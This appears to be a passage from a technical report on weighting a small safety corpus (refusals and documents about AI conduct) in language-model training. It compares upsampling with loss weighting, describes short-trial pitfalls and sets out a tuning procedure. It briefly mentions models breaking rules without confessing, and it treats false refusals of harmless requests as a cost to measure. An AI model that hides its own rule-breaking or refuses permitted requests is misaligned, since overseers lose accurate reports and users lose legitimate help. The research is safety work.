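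Like admissions of ignorance, confessions are limited to what a model recognises. The researchers found that models were more likely to fail to confess when they had been confused than when they had broken the rules on purpose.

The judge doesn't need to know the correct answer in advance, so OpenAI can add confessions to ordinary reinforcement learning tasks instead of building a separate dataset. The weight then depends on the share of tasks that end with a confession and the size of the confession reward. Barak and colleagues give no figures for either and report no experiment that varied them.

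## Setting the weight and reducing the need to repeat

Developers can give safety data more influence by showing it more often or by multiplying its loss. Both methods push the model in the same direction on average, but a large multiplier on very rare examples makes training noisier and may do less than the developer expects. With either method, developers usually choose the weight from short trial runs, which can be badly misleading because they repeat scarce data less than the full run will. Researchers have studied these problems mostly on translation, mathematics, images and encyclopedia articles, so applying their results to safety data is an inference.

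### The same average update

Suppose safety examples make up a fraction *q* of the available data, and a developer wants them to have a weight of *h*. With upsampling, the developer draws safety examples with probability *h*. With loss weighting, the draws stay at the natural rate, and the developer multiplies the loss on each safety example by *h*/*q* and the loss on each generic example by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *q*). The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, is then on average

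*q* × (*h*/*q*) × G_safety + (1 − *q*) × ((1 − *h*)/(1 − *q*)) × G_generic = *h* × G_safety + (1 − *h*) × G_generic

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that upweighting the loss gives exactly the same average gradient as upsampling, for any number of sources. For example, one pass through a 50-million-token safety corpus makes up 0.1% of a 50-billion-token midtraining run. To raise its weight to 1%, a developer can train on it ten times, or once with its loss multiplied by about 10.

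The methods differ because a model trains on small batches rather than on the whole dataset at once. If a batch has 1,000 examples and 0.1% of the data is safety data, more than a third of batches contain no safety examples, and most of the others contain one or two. Upsampling the safety data to 1% puts about ten safety examples in a typical batch.

### Noisier updates

Loss weighting concentrates the influence of the safety data in a few large updates. If every example had a gradient of the same size, the average squared update from one example, compared with upsampling, would be

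*h*²/*q* + (1 − *h*)²/(1 − *q*)

With *q* at 0.1%, this is 1.08 for a weight of 1% (a multiplier of 10) and 10.8 for a weight of 10% (a multiplier of 100). The smaller multiplier therefore adds little noise overall, while the larger one adds a lot.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested this on models that translate from English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and Romanian, with only 600,000. The size of the gradient varied much more from batch to batch with loss weighting (a variance of 2.25) than with upsampling (0.62). The models also learned Romanian faster with upsampling, and the gap grew as the researchers gave Romanian more weight. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss.

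Heavy upsampling sped up learning, but in the runs with French as the common language, it made the model overfit Romanian while its French was still improving. To address this, the researchers upsampled heavily in the first half of training and returned to the natural shares in the second. Compared with using natural shares throughout, this raised translation scores in an eight-language test by 3.1 points for the scarce languages and lowered them by 0.2 for the common ones. Upsampling heavily throughout did about as well on the scarce languages but was 1.5 points worse on the common ones.

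A safety developer should be careful about copying that schedule, since models retain text best when it comes late in training, and later training can weaken a learned behaviour.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, also found this advantage of upsampling outside translation, in regression, classification and a reinforcement learning task.

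### Adaptive optimisers can cancel a loss weight

Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar adaptive optimiser. Unlike plain gradient descent, these optimisers divide each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, which can cancel much of the effect of a loss weight.

In an extreme case, a parameter receives gradients only from safety examples, and one such example arrives every 100 batches. Multiplying its loss by 100 makes both the gradient and the running average 100 times larger, so the update stays the same. If the developer instead upsamples until every batch contains a safety example, the parameter gets 100 updates instead of one. With a common setting for the running average (β₂ = 0.95) and no momentum, each of the rare updates is about 4.5 times normal size, so upsampling still moves the parameter about 22 times as far. Real parameters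 also receive gradients from generic data, so the cancellation is only partial.

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, proved that a related problem affects rare words. Each time a token is not the next one in the text, training lowers its score slightly, and each time it is, training raises its score a lot. The running average is largest just after the token appears, so the optimiser shrinks the upward push the most. For a token that appears regularly, once every *N* batches, the model's probability settles at approximately this fraction of the token's true frequency:

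κ / (2 × (e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = *N* × (1 − β₂)

With β₂ at 0.95, a token that appears every 20 batches is weighted at about 77% of its true frequency, and one that appears every 200 batches at about 3%. The shortfall was larger in simulations where such rare tokens arrived at random. Lowering the learning rate didn't remove this bias, but plain gradient descent didn't have it.

Kar studied single tokens in small models, so the formula doesn't predict how well a model will learn a rare kind of example. But it supports spreading scarce data evenly as a precaution, so that most batches contain some of it. Larger batches help for the same reason.

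### Loss weights fade once a model fits its data

Loss weights can lose their influence late in training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, giving one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relationship to how often a classifier answered "dog".

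The effect of loss weights fades as a model fits its training data, because a weight multiplies the model's error and that error shrinks to almost nothing. If a language model gives the correct token a probability of 99.9%, the gradient on that token's score is 0.001. Multiplying the loss by 10 raises it to 0.01, still far below the 0.5 from an unweighted token with a probability of 50%. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and a small rerun of the experiments, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion.

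Removing examples of one animal had a lasting effect that loss weights couldn't undo. Repeating examples might not have worked any better, because the theory behind the experiment implies that the final boundary between classes depends on which examples the model has seen, not how often. Once a model fits its refusal examples, training on new requests should therefore help more than raising the loss weight or making another pass over the same examples.

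The effect of loss weights probably fades too slowly to be a problem in most fine-tuning. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights lasted for over 100 passes through the data, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In Xue and colleagues' experiments on real refusals, the model refused more harmless requests when refusals had a higher loss weight, which also suggests that the effect lasts through fine-tuning. In pretraining, most text is too unpredictable for a model to fit perfectly, but a small safety corpus repeated many times could be an exception.

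### A moderate loss weight on data in every batch

A recent experiment provides better evidence for loss weighting. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge for every token of mathematics. In some runs, they gave mathematics twice the loss weight of knowledge without changing the data.

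| Loss weight on mathematics | MMLU (academic knowledge) | GSM8K (word problems in mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as knowledge | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Twice that of knowledge | 32.3% | 38.6% |

Doubling the loss weight improved both the mathematics and knowledge scores, including when a quarter of the data was mathematics. Higher weights improved mathematics further but eventually lowered the knowledge score.

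This happens because upsampling changes both how much of each source the model sees and how strongly each source moves its parameters. The best amount of data for a source may not give it the best step size. In a simplified linear model, Li, Zhang and colleagues proved that if each source has its own best learning rate, no mixture trained with a shared learning rate can match the results of separate rates on both sources.

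This result is compatible with the translation experiments. Mathematics made up an eighth of the data, so it appeared regularly, and a multiplier of 2 added little noise. Romanian made up about 1% of the English–Czech data, and matching the heaviest upsampling required a multiplier of about 27. Li, Xu and colleagues also compared the methods at equal weight, while the newer experiment tested whether more weight helps when no generic data is replaced.

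Li, Zhang and colleagues also describe an automatic rule that sets each source's weight in proportion to 1/√loss, so predictable text gets more weight. In a 240-billion-token run with knowledge, mathematics and code, the rule improved all five benchmark scores, by 7.8 points on average. It could be a poor choice for safety data. Refusals with stock wording have a low average loss, so the rule would upweight them. In Kim and Kim's experiments, upweighting bare stock refusals caused more false refusals. Rare-domain facts are hard to predict, so they would get less weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not evaluate safety, and most of their results come from single runs.

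### Why short trial runs mislead

Testing several weights at full length is expensive, so developers usually test them in shorter runs. But a run one-sixteenth as long, with the same scarce dataset and weight, repeats that dataset only one-sixteenth as many times. A weight that would cause severe overfitting in the full run can therefore look harmless in the shorter one.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the resulting error. They mixed web text with 117 million tokens of WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles, and looked for the share of WikiText in the mix that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. To correct the error, they shrank the scarce dataset in proportion to the run. A trial with a sixteenth of the training tokens also uses a sixteenth of the WikiText, so any share produces the same number of passes over WikiText as in the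 full run.

The table gives the best share of WikiText for a 1.17-billion-parameter model.

| Training tokens | Using all of WikiText | Shrinking WikiText with the run |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 15% |

In the shortest run with the whole dataset, training on WikiText alone made only two passes over it, too few to do harm. A developer who relied on that result would set WikiText's share of the training data at 100% when the right share was 15%, an error of 85 percentage points. Shrinking the dataset cut the error to 10 points. When medical abstracts replaced WikiText, shrinking the dataset cut the error from 70 points to 15.

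An error of 0.10 is large when the best share is small. The matched trial pointed to 5% when the best share was 15%, so it was too low by a factor of three, and for medical abstracts it was too low by a factor of four. Zhou and colleagues tested shares in steps of 5 percentage points, which is far too coarse for safety data with a weight near 1%. A developer should test weights that differ by a constant factor, such as 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and expect a single short trial to suggest too low a weight.

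Longer trials also help. The researchers extrapolated from trials of two lengths, without shrinking WikiText, and got within 0.09 of the best share. This used 19% of the full run's tokens per setting instead of 6%. With three lengths (44% of the tokens), extrapolation was clearly better than the matched method. Matching repetitions is therefore most useful when a developer can run trials at only one short length.

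For a 30-million-parameter model, shrinking the dataset raised the estimate's error on WikiText from 0.25 to 0.55. That model did best with about 24 passes in the full run, compared with about 5 for the largest model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model this small needs more distinct text than the shrunken dataset contains.

A safety corpus could cause a similar failure in a larger model. Planted behaviours needed a minimum number of examples, so a trial with a sixteenth of the refusals for a rare kind of request could fall below that minimum and show no effect. A developer would then wrongly conclude that those refusals were useless.

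### Shrinking the model as well

Zhou and colleagues kept the model the same size and shortened the run, whereas Li, Gu and colleagues recommend testing on a smaller model at equal tokens per parameter. Combining the methods means shrinking the model, the run and the scarce dataset by the same factor. This keeps the repetition count and the tokens per parameter at their planned values, and a trial at an eighth of the scale uses about 1/64 of the full run's compute. No experiment has tested the combination. It is also unclear whether tokens per parameter in midtraining should include pretraining tokens, so scaling both stages is safest.

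A scaling law can replace some trials, but only if it accounts for repetition. Sedova and colleagues used several formulas to recommend a mixture weight for their scarce datasets, then measured how many training tokens each recommended weight wasted compared with the best weight. The median waste was 88% for a formula that treated repeated tokens as new and 26% for their own law, but in the worst tenth of cases their law's recommendations still wasted at least 76%. A developer should therefore still run tests and use the law to choose which weights to try.

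Sedova and colleagues also used the law to set separate repetition counts for several scarce sources at once. With counts of 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for scientific papers, they got a lower average loss than with the best mixture weighted by dataset size. This suggests that a developer can set separate counts for refusals and for documents about AI conduct, instead of one count for the whole safety corpus.

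### Broadening the filter

Developers often create the data shortage by filtering strictly. Sedova and colleagues scored web pages for quality and built target datasets of different sizes, from the top 1% (26 million tokens) to the top 20% (982 million). With the top 1% of pages, the model overfitted at every weight they tried above 10%, but with the top 10%, it did not overfit at weights up to 40%.

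After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.33 for the top 10% of the data and 2.80 for the top 1%. Loss was measured on the text that defines high quality for the classifier, so the broader filter did better even on the kind of text the stricter filter selects for. For runs shorter than about 5 billion tokens, the top 5% did better than the top 10%, because its higher quality mattered more than the extra repetition.

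Jha and colleagues found that one pass over unfiltered web text was better than 32 passes over a strictly filtered version. They expect a moderate filter with some repetition to beat both. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports a more favourable result for strict filtering, but it used different filters and at most ten passes, which are much less harmful than 32.

Developers can relax their standards for safety data to accept stories with clumsy prose, or refusals of less typical requests, which adds variety at little risk. Accepting examples with wrong answers can be dangerous, however. Zhang and colleagues found that training on a random sample of a noisy safety dataset made their models comply with more harmful requests. Having a model rewrite existing examples also produces new text, though it may add less variety than it appears to.

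### Dropout and masking

When more data isn't available, regularisation can reduce the harm from repetition. Jha and colleagues tested several methods on models that repeated their entire training corpus:

- Dropout helped most at high repetition counts, but strong dropout made the model worse when there was little repetition.
- Output masking, which randomly removes the whole output of a layer's feed-forward block for some tokens, gave similar protection at a lower cost when there was little repetition.
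- Weight decay between 0.05 and 0.4 made no measurable difference, and neither did limiting the size of each update.

Mixture-of-experts models usually do worse than dense ones when data is repeated, but with strong masking-based regularisation they did better even after more than 64 passes. Still, no method made repeated data as good as the same amount of new data.

The weight decay result conflicts with that of Lovelace and colleagues, who sharply reduced overfitting by increasing weight decay tenfold. Jha and colleagues note that this increase also made models worse when they trained on their data only once.

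This drawback matters when safety data makes up only 1% of the mixture. Dropout and weight decay normally apply to every batch, so a developer would weaken learning from the 99% of text that never repeats in order to limit overfitting on the 1% that does. Both are easier to justify in fine-tuning, where much of the data repeats. In Byrd and Lipton's image experiments, penalising large parameters, as weight decay does, restored some of the effect of loss weights, but dropout did not.

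### Replaying pretraining data

A developer can mix some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, which is called replay. The supply of pretraining text is large enough that replayed text rarely needs to repeat, unlike ordinary instructions, which the model sees on every pass. *Scaling laws for forgetting during finetuning with pretraining data injection* (Béthune et al., 2025) found that as little as 1% of pretraining data in the fine-tuning mixture was enough to prevent a model from forgetting the pretraining text.

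Preventing overfitting seems to require more, since even the 10% to 20% of generic text in Baek and colleagues' fine-tuning only slowed it.

Replay can also work in the other direction, by including some safety data in later stages. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics first and general knowledge afterwards. Its GSM8K score fell by almost 18 points during the second stage, to under 1%. A model trained on the same tokens, mixed throughout, ended at 28%. The effects of safety documents that appear only in an early stage could fade similarly, although many of the effects of Tice and colleagues' documents survived fine-tuning.

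Replayed web text probably does little to prevent false refusals, because it rarely shows an assistant answering a request that only sounds dangerous. Training on borderline examples that do show this addresses the problem more directly.

### A procedure for a 50-million-token safety corpus

Suppose a developer wants to add 50 million tokens of safety data, including refusals and documents about AI conduct, to a 50-billion-token midtraining run for an 8-billion-parameter model. The thresholds below are examples, and a developer should set its own before seeing any results.

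1. **Set aside test data.** Hold out whole scenarios and types of request instead of random examples, so that paraphrases of the test items don't remain in training. The 50 million tokens are what is left.

2. **Compute the repetition counts.** One pass is 50 million / 50 billion, or 0.1% of the mixture. Each additional pass adds another 0.1%.

3. **Choose trial weights.** Reasonable choices are 0%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 1% and 2%, which correspond to 0, 1, 4, 10 and 20 passes. The run without safety data is the control. Twenty passes is about the highest count that worked best for German in a mixture, and midtraining often ends with a falling learning rate, which lowers the number of passes a model tolerates.

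4. **Run small trials.** Use a 1-billion-parameter model, 6.25 billion midtraining tokens and 6.25 million safety tokens, with the same mix of safety categories and the same learning rate schedule as the full run. The five trials together cost about 8% of the compute of full midtraining, not counting pretraining of the small model. Run the control twice to see how much scores vary by chance.

5. **Fine-tune every trial model in the same way before comparing them.** The ranking of Tice and colleagues' models changed at this stage.

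6. **Measure safety, false refusals and general ability.** Test the violation rate on new harmful requests and reworded training requests, and the false refusal rate on both borderline and ordinary requests. For documents about AI conduct, include realistic agent tests as well as multiple-choice scenarios. Test general ability with benchmarks, loss on held-out web text and a copying task.

7. **Stop raising the weight when the gain disappears or the cost is too high.** For example, stop if the next weight lowers the violation rate by less than 3 points, raises borderline false refusals more than 3 points above the control, or lowers the average benchmark score by more than the two control runs differ. Also stop if loss on held-out safety data rises. Keep the last weight that passed.

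8. **Check the full-size model during training.** At a weight of 1%, it completes a pass every 5 billion tokens, which is a convenient interval for saving a copy. If loss on held-out safety data rises twice in a row while training loss on the safety data heads for zero, go back to the copy from before the rise and continue with fewer repeats or new examples. After fine-tuning, measure false refusals again, since they often rise with model size.

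The number of test requests limits how small a difference the developer can detect. If two models each have a false refusal rate of about 10% on 1,000 separate requests, a difference below roughly 2.6 points could easily be chance. With 250 requests, the figure is about 5.3 points. To use a threshold of 3 points, the developer therefore needs about 1,000 requests.

If no weight lowers violations enough within these limits, more passes are unlikely to help. The developer could write new examples, relax the filter, add borderline examples or try doubling the loss weight at the best repetition count. Doubling the loss weight needs its own trial because it raises the influence of the safety data, as extra passes do.

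| Step | What researchers tested it on | Tested on safety data? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the repetition count | Arithmetic | Holds for any data |
| Trying up to 20 passes in a mixture | Foreign-language text, mathematics and similar data | No |
| Giving AI-conduct documents a weight of about 1% | Synthetic documents about well-behaved AI | Yes, but with almost no repetition |
| Shrinking the scarce dataset in trials | Encyclopedia articles and medical abstracts | No |
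| Using a smaller model at equal tokens per parameter | Code, mathematics, encyclopedia and medical text | No |
| Comparing models after fine-tuning | Synthetic documents about well-behaved AI | Yes |
| Measuring violations and false refusals together | Refusals and borderline examples | Yes, mostly in fine-tuning |
| Doubling the loss weight | Mathematics in pretraining | No, though one fine-tuning experiment varied the loss weight on refusals |
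| Stopping at fixed thresholds | Nothing | No |
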